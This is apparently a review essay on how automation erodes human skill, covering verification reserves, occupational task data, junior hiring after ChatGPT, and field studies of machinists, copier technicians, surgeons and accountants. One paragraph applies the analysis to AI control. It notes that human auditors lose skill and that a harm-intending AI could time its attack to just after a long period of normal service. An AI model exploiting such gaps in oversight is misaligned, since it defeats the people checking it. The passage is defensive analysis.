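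A firm whose workers can't leave has a target level of skill. At that level, a little more skill would raise the wage by as much as it raises expected output during AI failures, minus the output lost in building the skill. In one example, the AI completes half of a standard workload correctly and will fail 35 percent of the time in the next period. The formula then gives a target at which a person working alone can complete about 25 percent of the workload. If the AI's future failure rate is 30 percent instead, the target falls to about 8 percent. Every worker in the example would stay above that without practice, so the firm stops paying for it. The drop is so steep partly because of the wage curve used, but the direction is general, since a firm has less reason to keep workers in practice when its AI will fail less often.

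The firm spends most on its least-skilled workers, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. Once workers can move between firms, its spending depends on how much they value the skill a job builds. If they value it little, the firm invests less than before, since some workers will leave with skills it paid for. If they value it a lot, firms may compete by offering practice, but mainly to more skilled workers, whose future wages gain most from it. One of two otherwise identical firms may also end up training people whom the other later hires.

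### Keeping people able to check

In the model by Singh and colleagues, improving an AI product gives firms a reason to neglect skill only if the product fails less often. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, find that a better product can have this effect even if it fails just as often. They consider an organisation where people and an automated checker both look for errors. When the checker is already good, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it.

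One simulation models an organisation that knows its people will lose skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. The checker works for a long time and then becomes unavailable.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
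| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6 percent of errors. With the best checker, the organisation has therefore given up most of its reserve, even though it weighed the costs correctly. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm gives up more. With the intermediate checker, its people catch 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent. These results are simulated, and some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. But they show that a weak reserve need not be a sign of carelessness, so telling managers to take the problem seriously may not be enough.

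Gan and Gan argue that the organisation should preserve the ability to catch a specified kind of error without the checker, until help arrives. The number of reviewers on the staff list doesn't measure this. If K* is the capability needed, q is the share that survives each period without practice, and newly started training takes L periods to have any effect, the organisation must begin with at least

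K* / q^(L−1).

If a tenth of capability disappears each period and training takes four periods, the organisation needs 1.37 times K* when the checker fails. With exactly K*, it would fall short in the second period. Retraining that starts after the failure comes too late for decisions made before it finishes. The organisation needs less if trained people are already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the failure restores skill.

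Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors without the checker. This added nothing to an organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already kept that much skill, but added about 15 percent with the best one. Tolerating more false alarms during a failure is cheaper, although someone has to deal with the extra flags. If reviewers wrongly flag 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5 percent.

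An organisation can test its reserve of skill by planting known errors in work that it has otherwise verified, then asking people to find them with and without the checker. It must also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan combine both rates in a standard measure, d′, which is z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly flagged), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of good work has a d′ of 1.645. A test with only 100 flawed and 100 clean cases has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to show that a reserve is far too low but too large to detect one period's loss of skill.

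Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep the license active. Gan and Gan would base such minimums on how well people detect errors afterwards rather than on hours worked.

They also apply the argument to AI control, a set of methods for safely using AI systems that might deliberately cause harm. In some of these methods, a trusted but weaker model picks out suspicious work for people to audit, and the designers assume that an audit will reveal any attack. If the auditors lose skill, the protection weakens even if the model and the number of audits stay the same. The simulated organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average over a long period, but 78.5 percent just after a long period of normal service ends. An AI system that intended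 to cause harm could wait until then to act.

### The case for letting skills go

That average also supports choosing the better checker. The organisation with the least informative checker misses 15.0 percent of errors over the same long period. It does better during failures, missing 23.0 percent compared with 41.3 percent, but failures are uncommon. If the aim is to reduce the total number of missed errors, the better checker is therefore preferable despite the weaker reserve. This no longer follows if errors during failures are much more numerous or more harmful than others, as they may be when the same event disables the checker and causes the errors.

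A human reserve is no use for some exceptions. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require an automatic response, and that a plant that can shut down cheaply should do so automatically. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be zero if a second, independent check remains or the decision can safely wait. Ide allows that AI may make some of today's expertise obsolete but expects much to remain useful, because people will still need to judge when AI output is reliable.

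Another objection is that people can learn without doing the routine work. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. AI may also teach skills itself. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than those in an active-learning classroom. The tutor made its students complete the reasoning steps themselves. However, the researchers tested students straight after the lessons, but not later without the tutor. How people use a tool also matters, as Shen and Tamkin found among programmers learning a new library.

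The two views make different predictions about unassisted performance. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, recording how much practice each team still gets, and regularly testing everyone on new cases without the tool. If Bainbridge was right, scores should fall the longer a team has had the tool, especially on teams whose practice has dropped most. If scores hold steady despite less practice, the skill was more durable than she thought. Randomly assigning extra training to some teams would show whether it can replace the lost practice, and at what cost.

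Such a study should also test newcomers who have never worked without the tool. Otherwise, a few years of steady scores might only mean that the veterans remember what they learnt before they had it. For newcomers, records of past work may not be enough, because *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that learners can use the same AI tool in two ways. The paper therefore relates several years of practice with AI to performance in evaluations that prohibit it.

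A fall in scores would not persuade someone who thinks the skill should lapse, so the study would also have to compare how much harm follows real failures of the tool in teams that kept practising and in teams that stopped. If the harm is the same, the practice was a waste of money. Failures are rare, so this comparison would take many teams or many years.

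## Records of jobs, tasks and wages

Governments have counted workers by occupation since long before anyone studied AI. These counts cover far more workplaces than a researcher could visit, so they offer a way to test whether work in general has come to need less skill.

De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2017), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, tested the deskilling thesis on the Industrial Revolution. They sorted the job titles of more than 30,000 English men, from 1550 to 1850, by the skill each job normally needed. The unskilled share rose from about 20 percent in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40 percent in the early nineteenth, mainly at the expense of semi-skilled manual workers. The share of highly skilled workmen, including those who installed the machines, also rose a little. This is roughly the split Braverman described, but machines were only part of the cause. De Pleijt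 and Weisdorf attributed the change in industry to the move from workshops to factories, and found similar deskilling in agriculture as land passed into fewer hands. Their method gives each job title a fixed level of skill, so it can't detect a job that became easier but kept its name.

### When a machine takes over part of a job

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, looked at changes within occupations. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do. Some bundles are hard to split. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The employer can't easily give the simple part of such a job to someone cheaper, so Babbage's saving isn't available.

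The hardest task in an occupation keeps out people who can't do it. If a machine takes over that task, less-trained people can enter, so employment rises and pay falls. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend more time on the hard ones. They produce and earn more, but fewer people are qualified, so employment falls relative to other occupations.

Two groups of American clerks lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results. Pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation.

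| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over much of the bookkeepers' recording of transactions and reconciling of bank statements, leaving largely problem-solving that needs specialised knowledge. Stock clerks lost some of the more expert parts of their job, working out prices and checking goods against specifications, and then mostly counted, weighed and shelved goods. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may also have fallen because more productive bookkeepers could meet the demand with fewer people.

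To test the model on other occupations, researchers measured how much expertise a task takes by the rarity of the words in its official description. Specialists develop words for things that they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a task that involves "conduits" probably needs more training than one described in everyday language. The words should also belong to a particular field, like "elasticity", which usually appears in economics. "Pernicious" is rare too, but it could appear in writing about almost anything.

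A word-frequency guide for educators gives each word a score of

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4),

where U is the number of times the word appears per million words, adjusted downwards if it appears in few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100, so that rarer words counted as more expert, then averaged the results over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation.

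The measure gives some odd results. It initially classed "mop" as a specialist's word, so the scores were adjusted using a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know. Even after the adjustment, dental assistants scored as more expert than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers score too low because their task descriptions use vague phrases like "improve efficiency". Still, occupations with higher scores generally paid more in both 1980 and 2018, even after allowing for workers' education.

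Autor and Thompson compared the US government's task lists from 1977 and 2018. The lists rarely word the same task the same way, so they used a language model to turn each description into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was near it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was near it. File clerks, for instance, had stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computers.

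The results for 303 occupations fit the model. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. Removing expert tasks was associated with lower pay, and removing inexpert tasks with higher pay. Separately from these changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and workers.

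These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore used the 1977 lists alone to predict how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules. About two-thirds of the tasks that had disappeared by 2018 were routine. Pay fell in the occupations where Autor and Thompson predicted a loss of expertise and rose where they predicted a gain.

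The employment result is weaker. It was statistically significant only after Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. Excluding them fits the model, which assumes that machines always leave some work for people, but it means the employment finding applies only to jobs that are partly automated.

The findings may help explain why the case studies that Attewell and Rule reviewed disagreed so much. The same computer could deskill one clerk's job and upgrade another's, depending on what else each clerk did.

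### Skills that wages don't measure

The rise in bookkeepers' pay doesn't show that any bookkeeper learnt more. Most bookkeepers in 2018 had not been bookkeepers in 1980, and employers may have hired people who were better trained to begin with. Autor and Thompson found signs that both the mix of workers and the pay for similar workers had changed, but couldn't separate the two precisely.

Skill decay is even harder to see in these records, because the accountants who forgot a process their software had been doing could have kept the same job title and salary throughout.

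In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives taxi driving as another example of lost expertise. Drivers used to need a detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation took over that part of the job, which Thompson says led to lower wages and many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to become a driver, so navigation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pay records can't show how well the new drivers cope when the navigation fails or sends them down a closed road.

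Autor and Thompson's model assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise for it any more. That may be a reasonable simplification for studying wages, but it doesn't hold for a warehouse whose computer lists forty boxes on an empty shelf. Someone has to work out whether the boxes were stolen, misplaced or never delivered. The stock clerk might know how to do this, or might have an expert to ask, or neither. A researcher can't tell from the clerk's wage which is true, or how many mistakes the warehouse makes. To learn whether deskilled jobs are less safe, the researcher would have to link changes in tasks to records of errors or accidents.

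### What might remain after AI

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tried a similar calculation for AI in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They matched conversations with Claude from November 2025 to the official list of occupational tasks, then asked what skill jobs would still require without the tasks people were using Claude for.

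Those tasks need more education than the average task in the economy, so the remaining work would need less. Travel agents, for example, would lose the complicated planning but still buy tickets and collect payments. Property managers' remaining work would need more education, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. If the calculation is right, AI's average effect could be the opposite of earlier computers' effect, since most of the routine tasks in Autor and Thompson's data needed less expertise than other tasks in the same occupation.

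But people can use Claude for a task without giving the task up. In 52 percent of conversations on Claude's website, users were learning, getting feedback or working through the task with Claude, and in 45 percent they mostly handed it over. Companies that connected their own software to Claude mainly used it to automate work. The calculation assumes that the task would leave the job in all these cases, so it describes a possible future and doesn't measure deskilling that has already happened.

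The January calculation also depends on who uses Claude and for what. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on the website, far more than their share of most people's work. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that uses had become more varied and that the average conversation involved a slightly lower-wage task than before. If AI use keeps spreading to less-skilled tasks, the work that remains after removing them will be more skilled than the January calculation suggests.

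### Hiring at the bottom of the ladder

Employment records can also show whether firms are still hiring the beginners who might become experts. The most detailed American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026.

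Researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 young people employed in the exposed occupations at the start, about 89 were employed at the end. There would have been about 110 if employment had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations, so the shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

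The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs at a higher rate. Base pay hardly changed, unlike the pay of Autor and Thompson's clerks, though the records exclude bonuses and shares. Changes in total employment also differed little by exposure. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the year to April 2026, employment across all ages fell by 0.2 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by 0.1 percent in the least exposed.

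Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, with no such pattern where they used it as an aid. Occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge had slower growth in entry-level employment, while those that rely on tacit knowledge had faster growth among mid-career and senior workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know and complements what experts know. However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer significant after allowing for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

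In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 percent relative to them within six quarters. Again, most of the decline came from slower hiring, and senior employment showed no break in its trend.

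Job advertisements give some indication of what juniors were learning. After 2023, the adopting firms became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in their junior vacancies. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of tasks from senior staff into these vacancies. Such a shift would be expected if AI were freeing juniors for more advanced work.

The decline started within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those employers expected too much of AI, hiring may recover. The measure misses firms whose staff use AI without the firm having recruited anyone specially for it, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

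### How much of the decline is due to AI

Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that part of the fall has an earlier cause. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones boomed during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30 percentage points from its peak. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 took relative employment below its level before the pandemic, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

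Iscenko and Curto Millet point to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduces their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But that sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how office jobs responded.

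Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found a link to AI. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains why their results differ.

Of the adjustments Brynjolfsson and colleagues make, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the gap most, halving it from about 18 points to 9. The payroll records can't establish which figure is better. The smaller one is better if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

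The size of the gap also varies between sources. By 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large national survey, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. Junior hiring in exposed American office jobs therefore seems to have slowed, but the slowdown may not extend to the whole economy, and it is uncertain how much of it AI caused.

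If the slowdown lasts, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts. Payroll records would be slow to show the consequences, because someone who failed to get a first job at 23 in 2026 would have reached the senior staff only in the late 2030s. A recovery in hiring would not guarantee that novices become experts, because in Ide's growth model it also matters whom they work for.

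## Field studies of machinists, repair technicians, surgeons and accountants

Researchers have to watch people at work to learn how they handle problems such as missing stock, and they have done so among machinists, copier technicians, surgeons and accountants. They didn't pick the workplaces at random, so their studies are better evidence of how people lose or keep a skill than of how often either happens.

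### Machinists

A machine tool is a lathe, milling machine or similar device that cuts metal to shape. Taylor spent twenty-six years trying to stop machinists from making the decisions about cutting, and after the Second World War engineers tried again with machine tools controlled by tape. In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) reconstructed the postwar attempt from project records, interviews with the engineers, and visits to factories.

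There were two ways to run a machine tool from a tape. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The tape copied the machinist's skill, and playing it back produced identical parts. In numerical control, whose designers hoped to do without that skill, a programmer started from the engineering drawing, described the cutter's path mathematically, and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

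Numerical control won out over record-playback, partly because the US Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959 and bought the first hundred or so machines for its contractors. Record-playback also couldn't cut the most complicated aircraft parts. But Noble thought managers also wanted to take control of the shop floor. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback complained, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why machinists couldn't write their own programs, most of which were simple. They offered technical reasons, conceded his reply to each, and finally admitted that they didn't want machinists to.

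These interviews are good evidence of what some managers wanted, but they didn't get it from the machines. Cutters wore down imperceptibly, castings changed shape when someone unclamped them, and the programs had mistakes. Such problems came up constantly and the programmer in the office couldn't foresee them, so someone who understood metal had to stand at the machine and correct for them. Many manufacturers put unskilled people on the new machines, then quickly saw their error and upgraded the job.

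Machinists also kept some control over the pace. In many shops, Noble found the speed dials set to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, which caused problems because machinists needed them to produce usable parts.

By the late 1970s, newer machines had a built-in computer, and anyone standing at the machine could edit the program. Noble compared two factories with the same type of machine, similar products and about as many employees. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers were allowed to make changes. If a program failed on the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, every machinist had learnt to program, and they routinely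 rewrote programs to suit themselves. When Noble asked one programmer whether this bothered him, he answered that "the operator knows best". A programmer approved each new version before it went into the library.

Kongsberg still had specialists, who dealt with customers and programmed the most complex aircraft parts, but its machinists could handle most exceptions on the spot. At Lynn, office staff made those decisions, and none of them were there at night to take problems from the shop floor.

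Noble attributed the difference to power. Kongsberg had an unusually strong union, which had hired its own computer researchers, and Norwegian law gave workers a say in new technology. The comparison shows that the same machines permit different divisions of work, though two factories can't show which division is generally better. An American plant provides a little more evidence. It gave a group of machinists some training in programming, control of their own scheduling, and no foreman. Turnover, absenteeism and scrap all fell. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying that extending it would cost too much in bonuses. The union's business agent thought managers feared losing control of the workforce. Because the plant made several changes at once, the programming may have had little to do with the results.

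Noble mostly studied large plants, many of which made aircraft parts. In 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a company that made software for toolmakers, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that such plants were unusual. He wrote that about 90 percent of the machines were in small job shops, where the machinist remained in charge, and that he had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist controlling it. The journalist James Fallows replied with an industry count from 1983, in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the machines. Kuttner may well have been right about small shops, but they were less typical than he believed.

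Surveys are better suited to settling this kind of dispute. In 1986 Maryellen Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of general upgrading. Her *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) used a survey of production managers at a random sample of American plants in 21 industries. Technology and products alone did not determine who did the programming. Blue-collar workers had the most opportunity to do it in small plants belonging to small firms, even after she controlled for technical and economic conditions. This supports Kuttner on small shops and fits Noble's view that managers had a choice, but it does not support the idea that they nearly always chose to deskill.

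In a later study, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming. The idle night shifts at Lynn suggest one reason. However, well-run plants might be more willing to trust workers with programming, in which case the efficiency would come more from good management than from who wrote the programs.

Even when machinists are allowed to program, their work could still need less skill overall. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one. Keefe (1991) used government wage surveys to follow 57 machining jobs through thirty years of numerical control. Average skill fell by about 1 percent on one measure and did not change significantly on others.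 That average could hide differences between plants like Lynn and plants like Kongsberg. Job grades can also be misleading. Noble found that some firms put their best machinists on the new machines but left the job in a lower grade, hoping that it would one day need less skill.

### Copier technicians

Xerox tried to codify the work of the people who repaired its photocopiers. Its manuals led a technician from a symptom through tests to a repair, so in principle someone could fix a copier without understanding it. Julian Orr was well placed to see whether this worked because he had been a technician himself. According to Stewart Brand's history of maintenance on Books in Progress, Orr joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979 to look after two experimental machines, and by 1984 he was studying the company's repair technicians.

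Orr (1996), in *Talking about Machines*, describes repair technicians' work as skilled improvisation involving the technician, the machine and the customer. When the manual didn't lead to an answer, the technicians told each other what Orr calls war stories, about how someone had worked through a baffling fault. They told these in the middle of a diagnosis, when they knew a great deal about the machine in front of them but couldn't see how the facts fitted together.

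Suppose a copier keeps reporting a paper jam when there is no paper in it, and all the manual's tests for that jam come out normal. A colleague remembers another machine that did this until someone replaced its power supply. The story gives the technician something to check that the manual did not suggest, though the cause may be different this time.

Sharing stories differs from escalation in Garicano's model, where an operator passes a problem up to an expert and learns nothing. A technician who has heard the story can fix the next such fault alone and tell the story to someone else. Technicians also swapped stories at lunch and during breaks, which a manager counting completed repairs might mistake for wasted time. According to Works in Progress' *Communities of Practice*, the technicians' daily work was very different from what Xerox thought it was, and this gap was needlessly holding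 the company back.

Orr's experience helped him follow technical conversations that would have lost most anthropologists, but it may also have made him readier to admire what he heard. We also can't tell from his study of talk about hard faults how often the manual was enough. If it dealt with nineteen calls out of twenty, Xerox could still have gained a lot from it, and might even have managed with less knowledgeable technicians and a few experts for the twentieth call. Orr found a drawback to such a plan that would be easy to overlook. The experts would have to learn from the cases passed to them what the technicians had been learning and sharing as they worked.

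### Surgeons

Trainee surgeons traditionally learn by doing more and more of an operation beside a senior surgeon who needs another pair of hands. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control several instruments from a console. The robot makes none of the decisions, but the surgeon needs less help, so trainees have fewer chances to learn by helping.

Matthew Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional open surgery at five sites, then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that the approved way of learning still worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery, where residents had little to do. Comparing the two let him rule out some other explanations, such as a general decline in teaching. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot than in open surgery. This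 affects many operations, since American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012.

This is never-skilling, and it happened although nobody planned to deskill the residents. Ide's model of how skill passes between generations would not capture it, because the model assumes that a novice who works for an expert acquires the expert's skill. These residents mostly watched, even though they were in the same room as some of the best surgeons in the country.

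A small minority of trainees became competent in robotic surgery anyway. They had started on it in medical school, getting less general training as a result, and spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings of operations. They also found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required more. Beane calls these practices shadow learning. In an article for managers carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership, he says that people tolerate them for their results.

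A patient bears some of the risk when a resident struggles without close supervision. A surgeon who specialised early may also have had less practice at open surgery, which the team falls back on if a robotic operation has to stop. It is also unclear whether other residents would succeed by the same methods. Those who put in hundreds of extra hours may have been more talented or determined to begin with, and observation alone can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of those traits.

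Beane sees a similar danger in programming. He told Communications of the ACM that AI often makes senior engineers faster but can harm juniors, who benefit from working with senior colleagues. That is a plausible extension of what he saw in hospitals, although junior programmers can practise alone on real code, which surgical residents can't do with real patients.

### Accountants

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at a Northern European firm of nearly 1,000 employees who forgot what their software had been doing. The researchers found the case by chance. They went to the firm in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, and three experienced accountants told them they were struggling with a task that a program used to do. The researchers changed their plans to study this, and by September 2020 they had done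 25 interviews with 16 people, including the program's suppliers.

The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but in this country the tax rules and the accounting rules spread it differently. If a machine that cost 100 loses 10 in value in its first year under the accounting rules but 25 under the tax rules, someone has to record the difference of 15 and track it in later years. Otherwise the differences add up to a mismatch that is very hard to trace.

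In 2008, the firm bought a program that did all this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. Its suppliers updated it whenever the law changed. The program could show how it had calculated its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at this.

The accountants gradually stopped following how the program reached its results. One, whom the researchers call Amy, often tuned out during training sessions because the program already took the new rules into account. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," she said. The accountants also stopped checking the reports, even though they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer that the program suggested.

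As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for taking outside courses and teaching the others. But it only encouraged the rest to attend courses, and it never tested what they knew.

Managers removed the program in 2015, though it had never broken down, because they wanted a single accounting system across the company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets. The accountant with the training disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax figures and the accounting figures, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old program did this or that anyone needed to. Since they didn't know about the problem, they could not have escalated it. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier, who had in effect become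 the firm's experts on call.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain deskilling with a set of feedback loops. People can make a burdensome task easier by practicing it attentively until they are good at it, or by giving it to software. Learning is slow and software helps at once, so they choose the software. If the software is very reliable, they pay less attention to the task. Their skill then declines, which makes the task harder to do without the software, so they depend on it more and pay even less attention.

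Managers are part of another feedback loop. The software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the staff practise less and rely on the software more. Meanwhile, the work is accurate and on time, so neither the accountants nor their managers can tell from the results that the staff are losing skill.

Bainbridge had predicted much of this from studies of industrial plants, and the interviews show it happening in an office. On-screen explanations may not help. The program's explanations seem to have made it easier for the accountants not to look things up, by reassuring them that they could if they needed to.

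The accountants relearnt the task by studying tax law and working backwards from old files to see how the program had done its calculations. Managers made training compulsory this time, and the staff wrote manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The head of the unit also wanted team leaders to stop telling people what was right and to help only when the team couldn't manage, making the leaders more like experts on call. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

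The researchers relied on what people remembered, and only four of the employees they interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived or after it went, so nobody can say how much skill they lost. Some had never had all the skills in the first place. Amy and Mary joined the department at about the time the program came in and had never learnt the finer points that their colleague Sue knew. Sue might have needed only a refresher, while Amy and Mary had to learn some of the work for the first time.

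It is also hard to say how common such cases are. Professional accountants who looked at the feedback loops found them relevant to their own work, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many firms are affected. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper by the same team (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), is about the same firm, so it doesn't add a second case. Few firms would want to tell a researcher that their staff had forgotten how to do their jobs, so a shortage of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

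In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considers the program highly beneficial but thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right that the program was worth having. It saved the firm a lot of work for seven years, but the firm then spent about two years recovering, with consultants to pay and clients to placate. Nobody seems to have weighed the work saved against the burden of recovery. But the managers chose when to remove the program, and they could still get help from the people who made it. If it had failed without warning just before the tax reports were due, or if the supplier had gone out of business, the same loss of skill would have cost the firm much more.

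## Trials of less-trained health workers using tools and protocols

Medicine is one of the few fields where less-trained workers and experts handle the same kinds of case and someone records the outcomes. Researchers can therefore measure how much worse less-trained workers do, and on which cases, and test whether a tool brings them up to the experts' level.

### Nurse practitioners and physicians

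Hospitals divided work this way long before they had AI. American nurse practitioners are nurses with a further degree who can diagnose and prescribe. They train for about half as long as physicians and earn about half as much. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health system for US military veterans, allowed them to work without a physician's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared the two professions using 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between 2017 and early 2020.

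The departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients than they gave physicians, so the raw figures are not a fair comparison. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 120 minutes on average, against 175 for physicians' patients, and fewer of them had a preventable hospital admission in the following month.

Chan and Chen found a fairer comparison in the staff rota, which departments set months before anyone knows who will fall ill. A patient who arrives on a Tuesday when two nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one than a patient who arrives at the same department on a Tuesday when there are none, and which Tuesday a person falls ill on is close to random. If patients fare worse on average on days with more nurse practitioners, the likely reason is that nurse practitioners treated more of them. The method would fail if those days differed in some other way, but the patients'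 ages and illnesses and the characteristics of the physicians on duty were much the same however many nurse practitioners were working.

This comparison gives the opposite result. Being treated by a nurse practitioner lengthened the stay by 11 percent, or about 18 minutes, and raised the cost of the visit by 7 percent. It also raised preventable admissions over the next 30 days by 20 percent, or one extra admission for every 400 patients. Preventable admissions are for conditions that often don't need hospital treatment if patients get good care earlier. Chan and Chen found no clear effect on deaths.

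The cost gap widened as cases got harder. Nurse practitioners spent 12 percent more than physicians on the quarter of patients with the most coexisting illnesses, and 25 percent more on patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, such as heart attacks and kidney failure. They were also 26 percentage points more likely to admit this last group to hospital. Across all patients, they ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often.

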